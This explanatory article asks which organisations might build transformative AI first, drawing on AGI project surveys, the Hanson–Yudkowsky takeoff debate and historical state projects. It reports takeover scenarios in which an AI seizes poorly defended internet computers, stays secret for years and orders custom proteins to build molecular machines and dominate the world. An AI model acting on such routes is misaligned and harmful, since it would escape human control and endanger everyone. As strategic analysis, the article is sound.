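# Which kinds of organisation could produce transformative AI first: single projects, firms, governments and human–machine teams

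## What it means for an organisation to produce transformative AI first

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Much of the writing about it covers when it might arrive and whether people could keep control of it. Which kind of organisation produces it first also matters, because whoever builds the system decides, at least for a while, who may use it and how much to test it beforehand. That organisation could be a single laboratory, a large technology firm or a government programme. Several companies or countries might also merge their efforts into one project, or the capability might grow out of a network with no single builder. In any of these cases, people and AI systems may do the research together, so that neither produces the result alone.

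### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI, from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is potential future AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that adopted this definition, stresses in a separate note that it has in mind a change far more extreme than people usually mean by a "transformative technology".

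Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy, state power and international security. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which describe what a system can do.

The effects of AI are hard to measure, and there is no agreed threshold for calling them transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. One, from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, refers to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power but sets no threshold for "radical". Even the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves unclear what would count as a comparable change. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, instead defines AI as transformative if it replaces humans in half or more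 of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, could meet that definition without any of them being generally intelligent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though sources differ on the standard. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI by its ability to reason across a wide range of domains and does not require it to be highly sophisticated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in The Conversation in 2014, described human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Matching a typical human is a lower standard than matching a skilled one, so two organisations could each claim to be first by using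 different definitions.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. Bostrom's definition, given in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*'s notes on his book *Superintelligence* (2014), covers any intellect that does this, so an enhanced human or a very well-run organisation could in principle qualify.

### Who was first?

Which organisation counts as producing transformative AI first depends on the definition, as a hypothetical case shows. A laboratory of forty people develops a new training method and publishes it. A large firm applies the method with a thousand times more compute (the amount of computation needed to train or run an AI system) and produces a model that does most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The firm keeps the model in-house for two years of testing. Meanwhile, a rival trains a slightly weaker model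 and sells it to everybody. Over the following decade, the rival's product takes over half of the paid work in several countries.

The laboratory was first if the test is invention, and the firm was first if the test is training a system that meets the bar for AGI. By Karnofsky's definition, the rival has the best claim because its product caused the transition. If thousands of narrow programs from hundreds of vendors had done the work instead, transformative AI would have arrived in the sense of *Forecasting Transformative AI* without any AGI, and no organisation could be called the first to build it.

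Training is probably the most useful test of which organisation produced transformative AI first, because it is the step at which someone has to bring together and direct staff, money and compute. But this test fits badly with defining transformative AI by its effects. When a firm finishes training a model, nobody can know whether it will change the world as steam power did, so calling it transformative at that point is a forecast.

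### Three questions about the builder

People often ask whether a start-up, a corporation or a government will produce transformative AI first. This combines three questions whose answers can vary independently, so the options are not alternatives within a single category.

One way these origins can differ is in how concentrated the work is. In a single-project origin, one team under one direction reaches transformative AI well ahead of everyone else. At the opposite end, many developers advance together at the frontier, a term for the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. Writers on the subject similarly distinguish a local takeoff, in which one project's capability rises far above the rest of the world's in a short time, from a global takeoff, in which capability rises across many developers at once. Concentration matters most if it yields a decisive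 strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

Founders, shareholders, a state, or an alliance of states or companies may control a project. An institutional origin is one in which the capability comes from a large firm, a state or a group of institutions rather than one small team. A project's legal owners may not be the people who direct it. Under soft nationalisation, the state gains growing control over private AI developers without any transfer of ownership, so a company could keep its shareholders while officials decide what it trains and who gets access.

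Another factor is the share of the research that machines do. In a human–machine team, people and AI systems work on one task, and the result depends on both. The team shows augmentation if the human does better with the AI than alone, and synergy, which is harder to achieve, if the pair does better than either the human or the AI alone. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the next AI systems, which then improve their successors, and the human part of the team may shrink towards nothing.

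The table places six forms of organisation on these axes. "Open" means that the form of organisation does not settle the answer.

| Form of organisation | How concentrated is the work? | Who owns and directs it? | How much of the research do machines do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | One team | Founders, investors, a nonprofit or a parent firm | Open |
| Large firm | One main team, or several | Shareholders, through management | Open |
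| Government programme | One project, or many contractors | A state | Open |
| Merged or international project | One project, by design | An alliance of companies or states | Open |
| Network with no single builder | Many contributors | No single owner | Open |
| Human–machine organisation | Open | Open | A large share |

Unlike the other five types, the human–machine organisation in the bottom row is not defined by its owner or size, and any of them could become one by handing more of its research to AI systems.

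The rows for laboratories and large firms overlap as well. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and Fitzgerald and colleagues list it as a Google project and among the largest AGI projects of 2020. DeepMind was a single laboratory with its own research agenda, but it was also part of one of the richest firms in the world. Had it reached transformative AI far ahead of everyone else, that would have been both a single-project origin and an institutional origin. OpenAI appears in the same list with both nonprofit and for-profit parts and an affiliation with Microsoft, so even its ownership is hard to describe in one word. A forecast that "a lab" will be first is therefore not very informative unless it specifies whose money and compute the lab can use.

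### Bostrom's five routes

All of this assumes that the organisation is building an AI system, but in *Superintelligence* Bostrom set out five possible routes to an intellect far beyond the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the enhancement of biological brains, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom described several ways researchers might develop artificial intelligence: borrowing basic principles from the brain, working out intelligence mathematically from first principles, or relying on brute computational force instead of deep understanding.

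Whole brain emulation would copy a particular human mind. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then trace the connections between the neurons, and a computer would run that map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no new theoretical breakthrough.

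According to *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the reading group on the book, Bostrom expected only small gains from biological enhancements such as better nutrition. But genetic selection might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, particularly if scientists could run many rounds of embryo selection within one human generation.

A brain–computer interface (BCI) connects a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing to it. Bostrom considered BCIs an unlikely source of superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. The remaining route is a large connected system of people, which might become superintelligent as a whole through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling what its members know. Bostrom counted the internet as one candidate.

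On Nick Bostrom's account, most of the five routes to superintelligence end in machine superintelligence. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument, shows only artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation leading to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form by itself, but its main effect, like that of better networks and organisations, would be to speed up work on AI and emulation. Bostrom argued that the limits of information processing in machines are far beyond those of any biological cortex, however enhanced, and that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He also expected partly successful attempts to copy a brain to lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone managed a faithful copy.

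If he is right, a company that sells brain implants or embryo selection is unlikely to produce transformative AI first. It is more like a supplier, though it could still affect which project is first by making one project's researchers better than another's. Embryo selection is also slow, since a child from a selected embryo needs about two decades to become a researcher.

### Counting the projects in 2017 and 2020

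Two censuses from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, show who was trying to build AGI. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project in the world, and Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the exercise in 2020. Both censuses used public material such as papers, conference proceedings and project websites. The second also used Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project counted as active if it had shown visible activity within the previous three years.

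The 2017 survey found 45 projects in 30 countries and the 2020 survey found 72 in 37. Most of that growth came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017 as well, they found that at least 70 projects had been active at that time. The like-for-like comparison by type of institution is the more informative one. (The columns add up to more than 70 and 72 because a few projects belonged to two types.)

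| Institution | Projects active in 2017, recounted | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 |
| University or other academic body | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 4 | 7 |

Projects were moving from universities to private companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered whether long-term AGI research may have begun to pay for itself through short-term profits, which would give companies a lasting advantage over academics. They found only hints of this. General enthusiasm for AI could explain the new companies, and much of the academic decline came from individual project leaders changing jobs or retiring.

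The survey found no large state programme. Only two projects were run entirely within a government, both of them Chinese. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, which is closer to Bostrom's emulation route than to most AI research. The Human Brain Project also had large-scale public funding from the European Commission.

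The count has serious gaps as a guide to who would be first, because it gives a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind. Fifty-three of the 72 projects were in the two smallest size classes, with roughly fifteen full-time people or fewer, while the largest had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough stand-in for capability but warned that it might mislead, since talent, funding, computing power and the soundness of the technical approach also matter and seldom appear in public documents.

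The choice of which groups to count was a bigger problem. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, is the technique behind today's most capable AI systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. The team excluded Google Brain, a major AI research group at Google, as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". That decision was defensible in 2020, when researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and the team noted that the landscape would look substantially different if it could. In hindsight, the survey's coverage was weakest for deep learning groups, which produced the progress that followed.

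The surveys were also limited because their searches were in English and relied on what projects chose to publish. Six of the projects active in 2017 were not publicly known that year, so the 2020 list very likely missed a similar number, and neither survey would have found a classified military programme. Fitzgerald and colleagues also accepted that AGI might come first from a small, underfunded group that got lucky, rather than from one of the four big names.

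## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether one project can outrun the rest

A small group that got lucky would matter much more if that luck could put it far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on their shared blog, mostly in November and December 2008. They held a live debate in 2011, and Hanson restated his side in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of the live debate and some later summaries.

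Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be enormous, and that somebody should be working on making it safe. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. In a summary in the same volume, Kaj Sotala puts Hanson's probability of this below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 10%.

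Yudkowsky defended a local takeoff, which he called "foom", and Hanson a global one. Hanson's version could also be very fast, and Yudkowsky took him to be predicting a world economy that doubled every month. The dispute was mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project.

### Why Yudkowsky expected one system to leap ahead

Yudkowsky claimed that at some point one AI would improve over weeks or hours until it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

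Yudkowsky's argument begins with the human brain. Natural selection designed it, and human brains then built up science and technology, but better science has never allowed anyone to redesign the brain, so it has stayed roughly constant while its products accumulated. Suppose instead that programmers ask an AI to find a better algorithm for storing memories, and the AI itself runs on the old algorithm. If it finds an improvement, it can install it and use the improved system to search for the next one.

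Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives a total of y = mt, which grows in a straight line. If she reinvests the interest, then dy/dt = my, which has the exponential solution y = e^(mt). Human progress had already been roughly exponential with brains held constant, so Yudkowsky expected something faster once the thinker's output also improved the thinker. He did not believe anyone could forecast a real AI by solving equations like these, and he kept to qualitative predictions.

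Yudkowsky's main argument was that self-improvement would either die out or run out of control. He compared it to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more neutrons and runs out of control if each leads to 1.0006. An optimising compiler that works on its own code, for example, gets faster once and then has nothing left to gain. Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stalled. Human programmers would therefore have to bring an AI to the critical point by ordinary work. After that, it would grow at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns were of exactly the right strength, and he thought that unlikely.

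More hardware could also push a system past the critical point. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. If it seized poorly defended computers on the internet, or just rented more cloud computing, it might pass that point without first becoming any cleverer.

Yudkowsky's case depended less on extreme speed than the phrase "weeks or hours" suggests. By the end of 2008 he was saying that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard-of.

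### Why Hanson expected growth to spread

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at a company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to believe this plan.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky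 attributed the failure to weak feedback, since better tools did little to improve their designers' minds.

Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the others. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy their inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. In Hanson's reading of history, the earliest form of life eliminated every rival, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

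Hanson was suspicious of the idea that an AI's growth must either fizzle or explode. Start-ups used to show investors "hockey-stick" forecasts, flat at first and then nearly vertical. A founder could say that half of all possible models of demand predict explosive growth, but very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Hanson counted only three sudden, lasting rises in the world's growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his estimate, an AI that went from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky said he had a different scenario in mind, in which humans would work for some years to reach the critical point, and the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more after that.

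At the 2011 debate, support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, and many people became undecided. Hanson, who lost fewer votes, gave little weight to his win because, in his experience, contrarians usually do well in such votes.

### How the premises have held up

About fifteen years after the debate began, the long blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the book for predictions that the rise of deep learning could test. For each one, it assessed whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. It rated Hanson slightly ahead overall, though commenters disputed several of the verdicts.

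**The number of insights.** Yudkowsky guessed in the live debate that about ten insights separated AI at the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two were very important. Hanson thought that most of the value in any technology comes from many small innovations. The post leans towards Hanson, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One commenter replied that the first system to reach a given level is always full of clutter, which later versions strip out, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would turn out to contain at most two real ideas.

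Both descriptions could be accurate, and the small fixes matter as much as the ideas in determining who builds transformative AI first. A tiny team can have a brilliant idea, but it cannot easily complete several hundred engineering tasks before a larger rival does. If the ideas are few and simple, they are also easy to copy.

**Content and architecture.** Hanson used "content" to mean everything a mind knows, as opposed to how it is built. He expected future AI to get its power mainly from vast content and computing resources, so he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc as bogus, and he was right. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that it might have too little content, or content in the wrong format.

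Hanson's broader point, that AI depends on large amounts of content, held up better, since GPT-4 and similar models were trained on a large share of everything people have written. But AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, reached a superhuman level at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky claimed it as strong support for his view. Hanson called it weak evidence, because he had always allowed for narrow tools that progress quickly without much content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leaves the matter open. One of its commenters argued that a system trained to imitate human text will run into diminishing returns near the human level, while one that generates its own training data need not. If so, human content may matter only during one stage of AI development. Public text also gives no project much advantage over the others, because anyone can collect it.

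**Compute.** Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or even one from 1996, though he called this guess very rough. But AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, relied on existing ideas and succeeded largely because its builders ran it on graphics processors and could make it much bigger. According to figures in the comments, algorithms became about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020 by one measure, while the compute used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

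Some commenters still gave this point to Yudkowsky, arguing that researchers' thinking time was the scarce resource and that nobody in 2008 would have known what to do with today's chips. That is a fair objection to the claim that compute alone explains the progress, but it doesn't make it plausible that a world-changing AI could run on an ordinary machine in a basement. A need for huge amounts of compute doesn't establish Hanson's conclusion either. It rules out most small groups, but a single rich firm or a state could still buy enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

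Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the project that made them. The AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that he could hardly imagine one system passing what it had learned to another. He thought that even two copies of the same program, if they learned separately, would end up with their ideas in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge on a standard one, after which sharing gets easier.

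The field converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, and the post counts this as a clear win for Hanson. The critics pointed out that companies still train most large models from scratch. A training update for one network is close to useless for another, and averaging two networks generally works only if they started from the same point and shared their early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4.

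Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of copying. Human researchers easily copy each other's methods, which lets rival laboratories catch up, but trained models have difficulty exchanging knowledge directly. Hanson's position is therefore stronger as long as people do most of the research and talk about what they find. Rivals would learn much less from a laboratory that stopped publishing, or whose AI systems made discoveries that its own staff barely understood.

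**Returns on self-improvement.** Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, rather than a thousand times. Hanson thought a factor of four was far too little evidence. Yudkowsky also believed that correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that you can notice a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

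Deep learning had not settled this premise by the time of the scoring, because human researchers had driven nearly all of the progress up to then, and the debate was about what happens after AI systems take over that work. One commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly ahead on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson clearly ahead on compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. By that assessment, AI has so far come from the kind of organisation Hanson expected, though the systems themselves look more like what Yudkowsky expected.

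### Later versions of the distributed view

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it, and many people will already be using that one to speed up their work. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is relative, since the world economy has never come close to doubling in a year. The important difference from Yudkowsky's story is that the leader's rivals have AI systems only slightly worse than the leader's.

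K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services moved closer still to Hanson's position. In his account, many specialised systems automate AI research piece by piece, and recursive improvement happens across the whole industry. Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of picture in 2008. He doubted that a system could perform like a human at biology research, for example, without being able to learn many other jobs, just as one wouldn't expect an economy to be able to make toasters but not light bulbs. Later general-purpose language models somewhat support his objection, but several firms can each own one, so generality alone does not make a takeoff local.

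### How a lead grows

The capability gap between projects depends on how fast capability grows, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leading project is three months ahead of the next one. The leader is then 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower, and the ratio stays the same as long as both keep growing at this rate. In general, a lead of L months with a doubling time of d months gives a ratio of 2^(L/d).

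Now suppose the doubling time falls to one month above some threshold, perhaps the level at which AI systems can do most of the research. The leader crosses the threshold first, and for the next three months its capability doubles monthly while the follower's grows at the old pace. The table sets capability at the threshold to 1.

| Months after the leader crosses | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
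| 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

After three months the follower also crosses the threshold and begins to double monthly, so the ratio stops growing at 8. The lead is still three months, but that now amounts to three doublings instead of three-quarters of one. If the doubling time had fallen to one week, the same lead of about thirteen weeks would produce a ratio of 2^13, or more than 8,000.

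The threshold doesn't need to be sharp. If the doubling time falls smoothly from four months to one, and the follower takes the same path three months later, the ratio still ends up at 8. A gradual takeoff of Christiano's kind therefore doesn't shrink the final gap by itself, but it gives other people more time to respond.

Followers can copy the leader, and the effect depends on what they copy and how soon. Suppose the follower learns the leader's new method one month after the leader crosses the threshold, and the method also works at the follower's lower level. The ratio between them is then 2.8, and it stays there because both projects now double monthly. The leader's lead has shrunk from three months to six weeks. If the method works only above the threshold, learning it early doesn't help the follower.

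The follower might also copy the finished system, for example by stealing it. If it can always reproduce what the leader had one month earlier, the ratio can't rise above 2 while capability doubles monthly. If copying takes three months, the follower is no better off than before and the ratio is 8. With weekly doublings, even a four-week delay leaves a ratio of 16. To limit the lead, copying has to speed up as AI progress does. Hanson's best historical evidence for leakage comes from farming and industry, where followers had far longer to learn.

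So far growth has been exponential, apart from one change of pace. To model non-exponential growth, suppose capability C follows dC/dt = aC^r, where r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

- If r is below 1, returns diminish. Growth is slower than exponential, and the ratio between leader and follower drifts down towards 1.
- If r equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio is constant. This is Yudkowsky's bond with the interest reinvested.
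- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio grows without limit.

With r = 2, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. A follower three months behind has a T three months later, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 3/(T − t), with T the leader's date and time in months. The ratio rises because each doubling takes less time than the last, so a fixed lead contains more of them. It is 1.25 when the leader has a year to go, 2 at three months, 4 at one month and 31 at about three days.

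Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must break down before T. The leader would reach limits of hardware or physics and slow down, and the follower would start to catch up. A very large ratio might therefore last only briefly, and its importance would depend on what the leader did during that time.

Yudkowsky's bond equation alone never widens a ratio, so he needed either a sudden fall in the doubling time or feedback stronger than r = 1, and he argued for both. Hanson held that economies are full of factors that speed each other up, but that the total usually still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. One of those jumps would behave like the threshold in the table.

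### When a lead becomes decisive

A ratio of 8, or even 8,000, is not yet a decisive strategic advantage. To judge whether a leading project would gain one, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares its head start with the length of the takeoff, the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a project with a head start of a few months will finish it before the next project begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to gain a decisive lead. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

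If we arbitrarily assume that a project in the example above could dominate the world once it was a thousand times as capable as at the threshold, the leader needs about ten doublings. With monthly doublings, that takes ten months. The follower crosses the threshold in the third month and is only a factor of 8 behind when the leader finishes. With weekly doublings, the leader needs ten weeks and finishes about three weeks before the follower crosses the threshold.

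A leader also faces more than its closest rival. If nine followers each have an eighth of the leader's capability, the leader has 47% of the ten projects' combined capability. That is much more than the 16% it had before the threshold but still a minority, and the total excludes every other company, government and army in the world.

It is harder to say how much power comes with a given ratio. During the live debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an argument by Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts in 2008. Shulman argued that whoever sold emulated workers that ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. Yudkowsky brought up a study in which the productivity of factories differed by a factor of five, yet the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% advantage would not win the market in practice, though only because real markets are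 inefficient. Hanson added that being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage, because competitors differ in many ways.

Yudkowsky expected the leading project to order custom proteins from laboratories over the internet and use them to build molecular machines that nobody else had, so it would not have to win by selling things. Hanson thought it would take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. If such a technology is within reach, a moderate lead could be decisive for the first project to reach it. Otherwise the leader has to overcome the rest of the world by trade, persuasion or force, and an eightfold advantage over its nearest rival may not be enough.

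## The Manhattan Project and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of one project reaching a world-changing technology well ahead of everyone else. It produced a bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested one. The US government funded and directed it, and people who want a government to build AGI often cite it. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which ran from 1982 to 1993, is a less encouraging precedent. It was also a state programme, and its subject was much closer to AI, but it had almost no effect on the computers people later bought.

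### What the bomb cost and who built it

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts six and a half years from that discovery to a working weapon. The US government did nothing serious for about half a year. It then left the work to a badly run committee for three years, during which the whole effort spent only $15 million. In September 1942 it put General Leslie Groves in charge and gave the project top priority for materials. Over the next three years, the project cost more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

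The Manhattan Project had cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, or about 0.75% of one year's American GDP. The United States was spending as much on the rest of the war every nine days. Spending on the project peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost up to 1946 at $2.2 billion, which is $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Planners had expected much less. One early estimate was $148 million, and according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), President Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush guessed $400 million in late 1942.

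The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on it in total.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.19 billion for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and only $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Industrial companies did much of this work under contract. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Tennessee Eastman ran one of the two main plants at Oak Ridge, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran the other. So although one general directed the project, it was a very large institutional effort that drew on engineering departments private industry had built for other purposes.

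### Paying for every route at once

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. The rest is chemically identical to it, so separating the two is very laborious. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work at scale, so the Americans tried all the plausible ones. The electromagnetic plant bent beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more sharply. The gaseous diffusion plant pushed uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A smaller plant used differences in temperature. Late in the war, engineers realised that each method was most efficient at a different level of purity, so they ran the three in series.

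The project also pursued a second bomb design that used plutonium. Reactors make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and extracting it is much easier than enriching uranium. But reactor plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early, so the simple uranium design, which fires one piece of metal into another, would have fizzled. Precisely shaped explosives had to crush the plutonium inwards instead, a technique called implosion. Luckily, Los Alamos had begun to consider implosion before anyone discovered the impurity. Ord suspects that if managers had foreseen the difficulty earlier, they might have given up on plutonium.

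The Manhattan Project's uranium route cost about three times as much as its plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. The first bomb of each type was ready within three days of the other. In hindsight, a plutonium programme alone would have been much cheaper, but relying on it in 1942 would have been risky, and the government was willing to pay for both routes in case one failed.

Even with all this parallel spending, the Manhattan Project missed the best method of enrichment. Its teams tried centrifuges but settled on a basic design too quickly, then abandoned them. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

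### Why it worked

Physicists knew most of the principles behind the bomb before large-scale funding began. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Ord distinguishes "insight", which comes suddenly from very talented people, from "grind", which money and ordinary labour can buy. The bomb needed a huge amount of grind, and scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost.

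But the share of the budget understates how much the insight mattered. Ord thinks implosion would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. No government could have trained more people like them in six years. The United States had an unusual number of great scientists partly because Hitler had driven many Jewish physicists out of Europe.

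The government was also the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb, so no company was trying to build one. No private rival was competing for the same physicists, and the bomb did not need to be cheap. The Congressional Research Service compares the project with American energy research after the oil crisis of 1973. That research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, and people generally regard it as less successful. It had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to compete in a market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had dropped.

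State backing alone did not guarantee success. All five major powers of the Second World War had atomic programmes, but only the American one, with British help, produced a bomb before the war ended. German scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite, rejected it as a reactor material and had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Japan had only about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had only about 50 staff in 1943. The American committee also wasted much of its three years. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists. Nobody discovered this until Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why there had been no reply.

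### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years and well over a hundred committee meetings choosing the design of a new kind of computer. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) jointly with Japanese companies, which lent it their researchers. According to an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the participants, reproduced in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, MITI paid about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four and 25 billion for the last four. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the total of about 54 billion yen to $417 million.

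The plan was based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, plus the rule that the mother of a parent is a grandmother. The computer can then conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother without being told which steps to take. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. Many inferences don't depend on one another, so a machine with many processors can carry them out at the same time. MITI's committee set a target of 1,000 processors making between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

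ICOT built that machine. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, by one of the foreign experts who assessed the results, gives its speed as 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range, and calls this "a superb result". ICOT also wrote an operating system and a new programming language for it. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that a theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that a later version solved some open problems in algebra.

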